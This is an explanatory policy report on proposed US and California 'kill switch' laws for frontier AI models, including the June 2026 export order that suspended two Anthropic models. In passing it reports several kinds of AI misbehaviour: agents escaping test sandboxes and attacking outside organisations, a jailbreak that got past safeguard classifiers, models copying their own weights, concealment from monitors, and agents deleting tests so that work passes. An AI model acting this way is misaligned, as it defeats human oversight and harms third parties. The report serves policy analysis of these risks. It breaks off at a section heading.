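# Frontier AI Developers and the Case for Mandatory Emergency Controls

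## What frontier developers and emergency controls are

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. "General-purpose" means that a single model can draft a letter, read an image, write software or operate a computer, whereas older AI programs did one job each. A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models. The best-known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. An emergency control, which the press usually calls a "kill switch", is a way to quickly restrict, slow, suspend or shut down a model that is causing or threatening serious harm. During 2026, members of Congress and officials in California proposed requiring frontier developers to keep such controls in working order and use them when the government orders it.

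How much an emergency control can achieve depends on where copies of the model are physically located and who holds them, which depends on how companies make and distribute these models.

### How companies train and run a model

Developers create a frontier model by training a neural network rather than by writing a program line by line. A neural network is a very large web of simple calculating units, in which every connection between two units has a number for its strength. These numbers are the model's weights, and training adjusts them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides the work into stages. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images and sound. Whenever its output is wrong, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. This takes weeks or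 months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but has not yet been trained to behave in a particular way.

Developers then adapt the base model for use through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and apply reinforcement learning, which means scoring the model's outputs and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from people's preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether code gives the right result. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. No one ever writes out the rules that the finished model will follow. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, by the report's estimate.

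Training produces large files of numbers, called weights, which a computer can copy like any other files. Running the trained model to produce an answer or an action is called inference, and for most users it happens in a remote data centre. When someone types a question into ChatGPT, the text goes to the data centre, where chips use the weights to compute a reply, which is sent back. The weights never reach the user's device. Other businesses can buy the same service through a programming interface (an API), so a shop's customer-service bot may run on a frontier model that the shop has no copy of.

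### Hosted models and open-weight models

When a developer hosts its own model in this way, every request passes through machines it owns or rents. The developer can refuse one customer, slow the service for everybody, disable a feature, or stop answering requests.

Anthropic did the last of these in June 2026. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department placed export controls on two of the company's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for all users. It restored the models later that month when the department lifted the controls. The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a hosted model and restore it, and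 that a restriction meant for some users can cut off all of them.

Even with a hosted model, cutting off customers may not be enough. A developer's own staff use models the public has never seen, and a training run continues even if no one outside can log in. Some of the computers involved belong to cloud companies. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported in November 2026 that California's proposals would have developers work out with their cloud providers how to restrict access, halt training and disable agents.

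With an open-weight model, by contrast, the developer publishes the files, and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. The attraction is that outsiders can study, adapt and build on the model without asking permission. They can also train it further to remove its safety protections. If the developer then discovers a dangerous fault, it can take down the download page, switch off its own copy and publish a warning, but the copies on other people's machines will run as before. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* therefore treats open-weight releases as irreversible.

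A developer that never publishes its weights could still end up in this position. A thief might take them, or a model with access to its own files might copy them to a server outside the company. Wiblin notes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the state's plan would make developers test for such self-copying and for other ways a shutdown might fail. Testing is a precaution against losing the weights, but it can't get them back. According to Al Bayan, the Californian officials concede that models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable.

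### Agents

Many frontier models now work as agents. To make an agent, engineers connect a model to tools such as a web browser, a command line, a store of notes or a payment account, and add software that runs the model in a loop. The model produces a plan and a first action. The software carries out the action and feeds the result back to the model, which produces the next action. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. The user may state the goal in one sentence and come back hours later.

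An agent's faults can do damage without a person acting on them. If a chatbot produces a command that would wipe a company's customer records, it does no damage unless someone copies the command and runs it, whereas an agent with access to the records runs it itself. Errors can also compound, because each step starts from the result of the last, and a developer may be running thousands of agents on the same weights, all with the same flaw. Anadolu Agency quotes Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat and the lead sponsor of the main kill-switch bill in Congress, as saying, "We are moving from AI that answers questions to AI that takes actions." He was referring to financial transactions, transport systems, and defensive and offensive cyber operations.

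Agents also make timing matter more. Shutting down a model stops it from acting, but does not reverse a payment or remove a program that an agent has already installed on someone else's computer. An emergency control that takes a day to work might be good enough for a chatbot that gives dangerous answers, but an agent breaking into other companies' networks could do most of its harm in that time.

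### The main developers in December 2026

The signatories of a voluntary AI safety accord, which the Trump administration concluded with the industry in September 2026, provide a convenient list of the American companies. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) names the chief executives who signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the White House lists SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, in place of xAI. Nvidia is included mainly because it makes the chips, so the list contains five American frontier developers. Of these, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google (which makes Gemini) have the strongest public models.

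The Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot also train highly capable models and have released the weights of many of them. A US federal or California shutdown law would have much less effect on these models, partly because the companies are foreign and partly because many of the weights are already public.

AP describes the models as solving complex, multi-step problems independently at an expert level and writing their own internal code. Some have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws. In 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models also got out of test environments and attacked outside organisations without authorisation. These incidents were the main reason emergency controls reached the legislative agenda.

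### Four things called a "kill switch"

No leading proposal for emergency controls would let an official shut down an AI system directly. Under Lieu's bill, as Anadolu Agency explains, developers would carry out any order themselves, and the Department of Homeland Security would have no direct access to their servers.

The meaning of "kill switch" varies with the speaker. When Governor Gavin Newsom of California ordered a study of the idea in September 2026, CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026) used the term for a shutoff that companies would build into their models. By late November, the governor's office was using it for the state's authority to order a shutdown, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. A person could sensibly favour one and oppose the other.

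A company can build **the technical ability to stop a model** without any law requiring it. Lieu's *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, gives a reasonable list of what this involves: stopping inference, ending users' access, suspending a particular account or pattern of use, and shutting the system down. The bill also describes milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one capability, or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version. A hosting company might want most of these controls for its own reasons.

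**A capability duty** is a standing legal obligation to keep that ability in working order. California nearly enacted one in 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to carry out a full shutdown promptly. Newsom vetoed the bill. A year later, a California Assembly committee analysing a draft of the successor bill, SB 53, noted that the new text was weaker on this point. The draft called for disclosure about the ability to shut down a model but did not require developers to maintain that ability, so on the committee's reading, a developer could have complied by admitting that it had no such ability.

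**The power to issue an emergency order** belongs to the government. It requires a trigger, an event or finding that must exist before officials may act, and it takes the final decision away from the company. In the Californian version, as Saxena describes it, officials could step in if the danger was imminent and the company was unable or unwilling to control its system. This power and the capability duty can each exist without the other, but neither works well alone. A company under only the duty would maintain its emergency controls but decide for itself when to use them, while a government with only the power might order a shutdown that the company can't carry out.

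**A duty to report incidents** does not stop anything by itself, but officials can hardly order a halt to something they have not heard about, and the developer will often be the first to know. Of the three legal measures, it is the only one that already exists for frontier developers. SB 53, which Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, and Illinois and New York have passed similar laws, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). However, the bar for a reportable incident is high, and the deadline is slow for an emergency. Newsom's advisers want to shorten it from 15 days to 48 hours, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. They also want developers to report any loss of control, even if nobody was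 hurt. Loss of control means that a system acts against its developer's or operator's intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it.

### The legal position

As of 5 December 2026, no US law creates a dedicated emergency shutdown power over frontier models, although the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June shows that Washington can sometimes get a model withdrawn by other means. Several bills in Congress would create such a power. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and will have to start again in the next Congress if it does not pass before 3 January. Another House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in the face of an "imminent catastrophic risk", according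 to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*. On 4 December, AP found no clear consensus about which ideas would reach a final text. In California, no bills are pending this week because those from the old legislative session lapsed on 30 November and members cannot introduce new ones until 7 December, as the legislative expert Chris Micheli explained to Zavala (2026) in *Newsom raises possibility of calling special legislative session for wildfire liability*. Four lawmakers have drafted bills that draw on the recommendations of Newsom's administration, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office on 4 January, has promised to put "real shutdown authority" into law, according to CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026).

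Whether a dedicated law is a good idea depends on three questions. Why should the duty fall on these companies, when others own many of the data centres and millions of people decide what to use the models for? What reason is there to fear that a model could behave in ways its developer did not predict? And which systems and companies would the law cover?

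## What the proposed laws would require

Two bills in the U.S. House of Representatives describe the emergency power in the most detail. The AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) would require companies to keep emergency controls ready and let the Department of Homeland Security order their use after certain kinds of incident. Under the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) (H.R. 9925), the Department of Commerce could also act on a danger that has not yet caused an incident. Some supporters of the AI Kill Switch Act have talked as though it covered such dangers too.

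### The controls a company would have to keep

Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 with Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican. The Secretary of Homeland Security would run the scheme through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the department's cyber-defence arm. Once the bill became law, the secretary would have 90 days to write a rule imposing the duties on companies, and would review the rule every year.

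Under the bill, that rule must require the company to have the abilities described earlier, from suspending a single account to shutting down the whole system. Either the company or the secretary may pick the account to suspend, on the grounds of a risk of a serious incident or a breach of the law or the company's terms of service. Read strictly, this clause requires the company only to be *able* to suspend an account the secretary names. The bill leaves open whether the company would have to suspend that account before any incident had happened.

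The Act is less firm about milder measures, such as slowing the model or moving dependent services to a backup system. Rep. Lieu's office, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), said that the Act would "authorize and establish" a graduated framework of this kind, but the text only requires the secretary to consider requiring one. That seems a mistake, because if a company can only stop everything, the government must choose between a total shutdown and doing nothing. Anthropic's customers experienced something like a total shutdown in June, when all of them lost access.

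The department would have 90 days to write the binding rule but 180 days to publish voluntary standards on how to shut a system down, so companies might have to comply with the rule before the standards were available. A company that failed in its duties would face a fine of up to $2 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Small or technical violations would not count if the company corrected them within 30 days of discovering them.

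Some of the bill's supporters think the capability duty would be good for business. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, compares emergency controls to the brakes that let a car go fast. He argues that developers who can monitor and stop their agents will win customers in riskier markets. If he is right, most companies will build these controls anyway, and the duty will matter mainly for any that don't.

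### When Homeland Security could give an order

The secretary could issue an emergency order after determining, in consultation with the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, that a "covered incident" has occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of, or interference with, a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage;
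- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing, including red-teaming, which deliberately tries to bring out harmful or unwanted behaviour.

The bill would allow a shutdown order only after a serious incident "has occurred". *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*, from Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes this power correctly. But the group's president, Brad Carson, in a statement published by Lieu's office, spoke of the government acting when a deployed system "poses a credible risk of catastrophic harm". The bill uses the phrase "credible risk" only in the passage on graduated measures that the secretary might require a company to have ready,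 not as a ground for an order.

An incident need not involve any damage, though. If an AI agent at a bank altered its activity log to hide a step from the bank's monitoring software, that would be concealment, and the secretary could act at once even if nobody lost any money. But if a developer's own tests showed that its next model could guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen, the secretary could not issue an order, because nothing would have happened outside testing. This would be true even if the developer planned to release the model the next morning.

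The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is very wide. Its examples are serious, such as a system that disobeys instructions in a power grid or other critical infrastructure, loosens its own safety restrictions, or obtains its own weights without permission. But they follow the word "including", so they do not limit the definition. An agent that is told to make a program pass its tests, and does so by deleting them, has arguably pursued a goal that nobody intended. Programmers see this often, and it does not call for a cabinet secretary's involvement. The wording on sabotage also does not specify that the AI system must be the saboteur, so a disgruntled employee who blocked a shutdown instruction would seem to qualify.

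In other places the wording may be too narrow. Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to two events of the summer: the Commerce Department's use of export law against Anthropic's models, and an OpenAI model's intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Neither clearly fits the bill's triggers. In Anthropic's case, outside researchers had found a way around a model's safeguards. A weakness in safeguards is not one of the bill's four kinds of incident, so Homeland Security would have had to wait until someone exploited it and the results met one of the definitions.

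The bill excludes what happens in structured testing, and according to Lieu's office, the OpenAI model had escaped from a testing sandbox. Because the bill doesn't define "other structured testing," a company facing an order would have good reason to argue that the exclusion covers such an escape. The government could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, and that a model which has broken into another company's computers is no longer in one. The government's reading is the sensible one, and the bill could settle the question with one more sentence ending the exclusion once a system affects anything outside the test.

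### What would follow an order

Any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could first direct a company to limit access or disable a capability before ordering a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, tell operators and users about the order as far as practicable, and confirm to the secretary that it had complied, all "as soon as practicable" rather than within a set number of hours. Officials would then verify compliance through audits, operating data, on-site inspections or other forensic work, and the secretary would report to Congress on the incident and the order.

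A company that objected could petition the secretary within 48 hours to reconsider, but the petition would not pause the order. This is hard on a company that turns out to be right, but an order that any developer could suspend by petitioning would be of little use against an agent breaking into networks. If the secretary did not answer within five days, the petition would count as denied. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order.

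The text has a more serious gap in how orders end. An order has no expiry date, and the secretary has no express duty to lift it once the danger has passed. A company could comply fully, repair the fault, and still need the secretary's goodwill or a court judgment to bring its model back.

A company that disobeyed an order could be fined up to $20 million a day. The smallest company the bill covers would earn $500 million a year from its AI system, so 25 days at the maximum rate would equal a year of that revenue. The same fine would be a much smaller burden for the largest developers. The secretary could also refer a case to the attorney general, who could ask a federal court to intervene.

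### How the FRONTIER Act differs

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, is the lead sponsor of the FRONTIER Act. Most of the bill concerns published safety plans, audits and incident reports. The emergency power in section 8 would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a developer's "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model on finding that the model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk".

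The FRONTIER Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of three ways: by giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it; or by evading the control of its developer or user. A risk is "imminent" if it is "present or impending".

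Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could stop the release of the pathogen-capable model, which Homeland Security could not do under the AI Kill Switch Act. Homeland Security could act against the agent that hid a harmless step from a bank's monitoring software, but the commerce secretary could do so only if the incident pointed to something far worse. The FRONTIER Act also covers models that a developer is still training or using only in-house. The AI Kill Switch Act does not expressly require companies to keep the ability to halt a training run.

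The definition of "imminent" requires only that the *risk* be present or impending, whereas in ordinary speech an imminent danger is one about to cause harm. A risk can be present for years before it causes any harm. Under a literal reading, any model that carries a foreseeable and material chance of a catastrophe presents an imminent catastrophic risk from the day that chance exists. A court might well read the word more narrowly, but if Congress means that the harm must be close, it would do better to say so in the law.

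This broad trigger comes with much more procedure than the AI Kill Switch Act provides. The commerce secretary would first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary determination. Before the order, the developer would get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the secretary explained in writing why there was no time. The developer could then apply within 10 days for a hearing, which the secretary would have to complete within 30 days of the application. At the hearing, the secretary would have to hand over the information behind the order and show that adequate evidence supported it. However, the secretary could choose the hearing officer.

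A provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the secretary would have to issue a final order with written findings. The final order would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding based on the facts at that time. Every order would have to include the conditions for lifting it, and the secretary would have to lift it once the developer met them or the risk had passed. Congress would receive a copy of each order within three days.

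Under the FRONTIER Act, no court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. A developer could therefore lose the use of its main product for up to 45 days without an ordinary hearing in court. A federal district court in Washington could set aside a final order that was arbitrary or unlawful, and the developer could appeal that court's decision. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, a developer could go to court on the first day, but the order it was challenging might have no end date.

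The FRONTIER Act also addresses evasion in more detail. An order would cover fine-tuned versions of the model, versions merged with another model, and later models trained in substantial part on its outputs. It would bind the developer's affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted in concert with them. It would probably not bind someone unconnected to the developer who had already downloaded the weights and was working alone. Each violation would carry a civil fine of up to $10 million a day. A person who wilfully broke an order could go to prison for up to 10 years, whereas the AI Kill Switch Act has no criminal penalty.

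Developers would also have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in Lieu's bill. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed independent verification organisation, a private body that assesses their safety measures. If the organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the commerce secretary within 72 hours.

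The FRONTIER Act would not expressly require developers to be able to shut down a model. Their published safety plans would have to explain how they respond to critical incidents, but not whether they can shut a model down. Regulators might add shutdown capability when they set minimum requirements for the plans. Until they did, the commerce secretary could order a developer to stop something without any assurance that it could do so quickly.

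The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office confirms that section 8 would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. The summary also says the bill would bar new state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risks. The barred subjects do not include emergency shutdowns, so a state might keep the power to order one but lose some of the reports and audits it would use to decide when. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

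### Kennedy's bill and the charge of haste

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a much simpler bill, the AI Emergency Button Act. It would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to give it a kill switch. The company would decide when to use the switch, and the government would get no power to issue emergency orders.

Kennedy's bill avoids the danger that officials will misuse a shutdown power, but it depends on the company making the right decision when a shutdown would mean losing customers, revenue and perhaps its lead over a rival. A company might also hesitate for legitimate reasons, such as uncertainty about what had gone wrong. The bill would help if the main problem is that companies lack the means to stop their models, but it would do little if the main problem is that they won't use them.

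On 16 September 2026 Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. As Anews reported, Paul warned that an open-ended mandate could reach search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. Instead, he proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks of superintelligent AI. Kennedy refused, saying another study could mean further delay. The next day Paul told reporters that regulating a whole industry in one day on the Senate floor would be "crazy", according to Fox News' *Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'* (2026).

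Paul's complaint about procedure was fair. Unanimous consent is a poor way to pass a rule for a large industry, and the Senate would have skipped the debate over definitions that the House bills show is necessary. His example of the doctor is a weaker objection to those bills, which cover only very expensive models and sizeable companies. A doctor would not have to build anything, but might lose a prescription tool if the model it runs on became subject to an order.

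The charge of haste also doesn't fit Lieu's bill very well. The draft on his website is dated 13 July, before the Hugging Face intrusion became public. Lieu's office used the intrusion to promote the bill 10 days later, but the drafters did not write the text in response to it. The idea had been before American legislators since at least 2024. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that senators of both parties expected none of the pending AI bills to move, although Amodei, Altman and Musk had all just called for the industry to slow down.

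### California, from SB 1047 to the 2026 panel

These proposals derive from California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to carry out a full shutdown. According to the California Legislature's digest of the bill, developers would also have had to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026 and give the state's attorney general the full report on request.

Much of the industry opposed SB 1047. Jackson, in *California Needs AI Law to Protect from 'Irreversible Harms,' Experts Say*, lists OpenAI, Meta, Google and Hugging Face among its critics, who complained of "technically infeasible requirements", while Elon Musk supported the bill. The infeasibility objection to a shutdown duty looks weaker now that Anthropic has withdrawn two hosted models from every customer and later restored them, but it still has force for copies that a developer does not control.

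Newsom vetoed the bill because he thought it would limit innovation, according to Local News Matters' *Newsom's AI panel wants more transparency from companies and testing of models* (2025). He appointed a group of academics to advise him, and Jackson notes that their 2025 report did not mention a kill switch. By November 2026, after a series of cyberattacks by AI agents, Newsom was promoting a plan that went further than the bill he had vetoed.

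The new plan is a report by California's Government Operations Agency, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names the outside experts who advised on it: Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office; Jason Goldman, the first White House chief digital officer; and two professors, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Rob Reich of Stanford. They recommend requiring developers to demonstrate that they can shut a model down, with containment procedures verified by a third party. They also recommend creating a power to issue emergency orders.

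According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, state officials could issue the order in response to an imminent threat of catastrophe or a serious risk of loss of control. The order would take effect at once, but the developer could immediately ask a court to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order when the danger was over. The Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update the state's safety guidance.

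On paper this is the best balanced of the schemes. It combines the capability duty in Lieu's bill with the early trigger in the FRONTIER Act, and it allows recourse to the courts from the start. But it is a set of recommendations, which are easier to balance than statutes. Much will depend on how lawmakers define a serious risk of loss of control, and on who decides that a company is unable or unwilling to deal with the danger itself, since a developer will nearly always be able to point to something it is doing.

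The evidence for an order would come partly from auditors, and the panel seems to doubt their independence. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the developers. CalMatters reports that the panel therefore suggests the state consider assigning auditors instead of letting developers choose them.

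Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that the panel also wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Such a cap would be a standing limit on research that has little to do with emergencies, so a legislator could reasonably support emergency orders but reject the cap.

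In late November, according to Saxena, Newsom asked lawmakers to pass his draft legislation within 30 days. They cannot introduce bills until 7 December, which would leave them little more than two weeks, so the charge of haste is more justified here.

### Objections to giving government this power

Klaassen and Frazier, writing in the national-security publication *Lawfare*, object that it is unclear what would trigger a shutdown and who would decide. Each House bill names a cabinet secretary to decide, but the two bills name different ones. If Congress passed both as they stand, the FRONTIER Act would forbid any federal official other than the secretary it names to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, unless the law behind the action expressly referred to section 8. The AI Kill Switch Act contains no such reference. A developer under an order from Homeland Security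 would argue that the order was void because the real reason for it was catastrophic risk, and this argument would be stronger in a more serious incident.

Klaassen and Frazier are largely right about the triggers in the AI Kill Switch Act. The rule of proportionality partly addresses their objection, because it should prevent a full shutdown over a deleted test file. But it limits what the secretary may order and does not affect when the secretary may start giving orders. The secretary also does not have to give the company written findings, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require the commerce secretary to do so before a final order. Requiring such findings, and some minimum level of seriousness for concealment and loss of control, would address most of the objection without making the bill less effective in a real emergency.

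Adam Thierer, in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, raises the possibility of abuse. An administration could, for example, find a "covered incident" at a company whose chief executive had criticised it, and overlook the same behaviour at a friendlier one. Even the threat of an order might win a concession on something else. Lieu's bill offers modest protection against this, because the company must appeal first to the official who gave the order or else go to court, and the secretary's report to Congress has no deadline. The FRONTIER Act offers better protection through fixed expiry dates, access to evidence and rapid notice to Congress, although 45 days without ordinary court review is long enough to do a company lasting damage.

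The government already has such power, which weakens the objection. In June it used an export law written for other purposes to get two models withdrawn. A statute with defined grounds and a right of appeal could protect companies better than that, especially if it closed off other routes, as the FRONTIER Act would. Officials might not respect the statute's limits, but that concern applies at least as much to the powers they already have.

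Thierer also warns of a false baseline of safety. Customers and officials might take compliance with the law as evidence that a product is safe, but a company with a kill switch may still be running a badly tested model. The risk is greatest under Kennedy's bill, which requires only the switch. Lieu's bill is slightly better. Homeland Security would have to inspect a company's compliance after the company had carried out an order, but the bill requires no drill beforehand, so the first proper test of the controls might come during an emergency. California's panel would have companies demonstrate their controls in advance, and both its plan and the FRONTIER Act would add outside assessments of the model's wider risks.

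The strongest practical objection is that a shutdown would harm businesses that depend on the model. A hospital, a bank and a software company may all rely on the same model, and a shutdown would cut off all three because of a fault that affected none of them. Lieu's bill would require the secretary to consider the danger to critical infrastructure when writing the rule, and the company to notify users of an order. An order under the FRONTIER Act could apply to particular users, purposes or channels of access and leave the rest of the service running. These provisions would help only if the developer had built controls precise enough to carry out a narrow order and its customers had a fallback. An earlier version of the model might be enough for a hospital's appointment system, unless it had the same fault. The emergency provisions of the two House bills include no compensation for customers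 who lose a service through no fault of their own.

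## What can be done without a new law

The US Commerce Department's order of 12 June 2026 forced Anthropic to withdraw frontier models under a law unrelated to AI emergencies. That case is the best available test of whether Congress needs to create a new power. Officials can also rely on the companies' own promises, reporting laws in three states and, in Europe, the AI Act, which includes a power to recall a model.

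### The order of 12 June 2026

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with its strongest protections yet against misuse for hacking. It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer protections, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Much of the protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that look dangerous. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that got past the safeguards.

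The government learned of the jailbreak partly by chance. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also contacted senior officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

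Officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that at 1 p.m. Washington time the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. Anthropic left them running. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

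Lutnick barred Anthropic from giving either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The order therefore applied to a Canadian visiting Chicago and to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone's access to both models but kept its other models available.

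### The government's reasons and Anthropic's reply

Bloomberg found no explanation in the letter of why the restrictions were necessary. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models. The two accounts are compatible because the export regulation requires a risk of that kind as its legal ground, and Lutnick cited it without giving the evidence.

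David Sacks, an adviser to the administration, said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that the order was a last resort after Anthropic refused to fix the fault or withdraw the model (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have come if Anthropic had taken the warning seriously.

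Anthropic did not think the warning was very serious. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. This had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known and that other public models could find without a jailbreak. Amazon's report also included one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including older and smaller ones of its own, and all of them could produce the same demonstration. The company added that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying the same standard to every developer would stop all new releases.

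Anthropic was defending its own product, but several outsiders agreed with the company. Anthropic showed Amazon's report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the contents. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company. On 18 June, Duncan (2026) reported in the *Washington Post* that the government had still offered no official explanation.

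On the public evidence, Anthropic has the stronger technical argument, but the government may have had other reasons. Herrera and Nolan summarise *Washington Post* reporting that the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out, and that officials had lost trust in Anthropic over which foreign companies were getting access to Mythos. Another possible motive is less respectable. The administration had blacklisted Anthropic earlier in the year after the company refused to let the Pentagon use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the defense secretary publicly celebrated the June order. An outsider can't tell how much each of these mattered, and the procedure did not require anyone to explain the decision.

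In the same statement, Anthropic said government officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that month, before the letter arrived, arguing for a power to block models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky, with protection against political favouritism. Anthropic therefore did not invent the position for the dispute, although a company in its place might also like a rule that binds its rivals.

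### How the controls ended

Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and to its own foreign staff. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, puts the list at more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 stayed restricted, so Mythos 5 came back first even though it had fewer safeguards. That order makes sense if the concern was who would use the model, since Fable 5 was open to the public.

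OpenAI delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, without receiving an order, and at first offered the model only to a small group of vetted partners, CNA reports. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he did not mind extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

The Commerce Department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then the company had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also flagged more harmless coding requests. Anthropic had also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and to notify officials quickly of significant jailbreaks. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) cites a *Financial Times*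 report that Lutnick said he lifted the ban because Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks.

### Whether export law is enough

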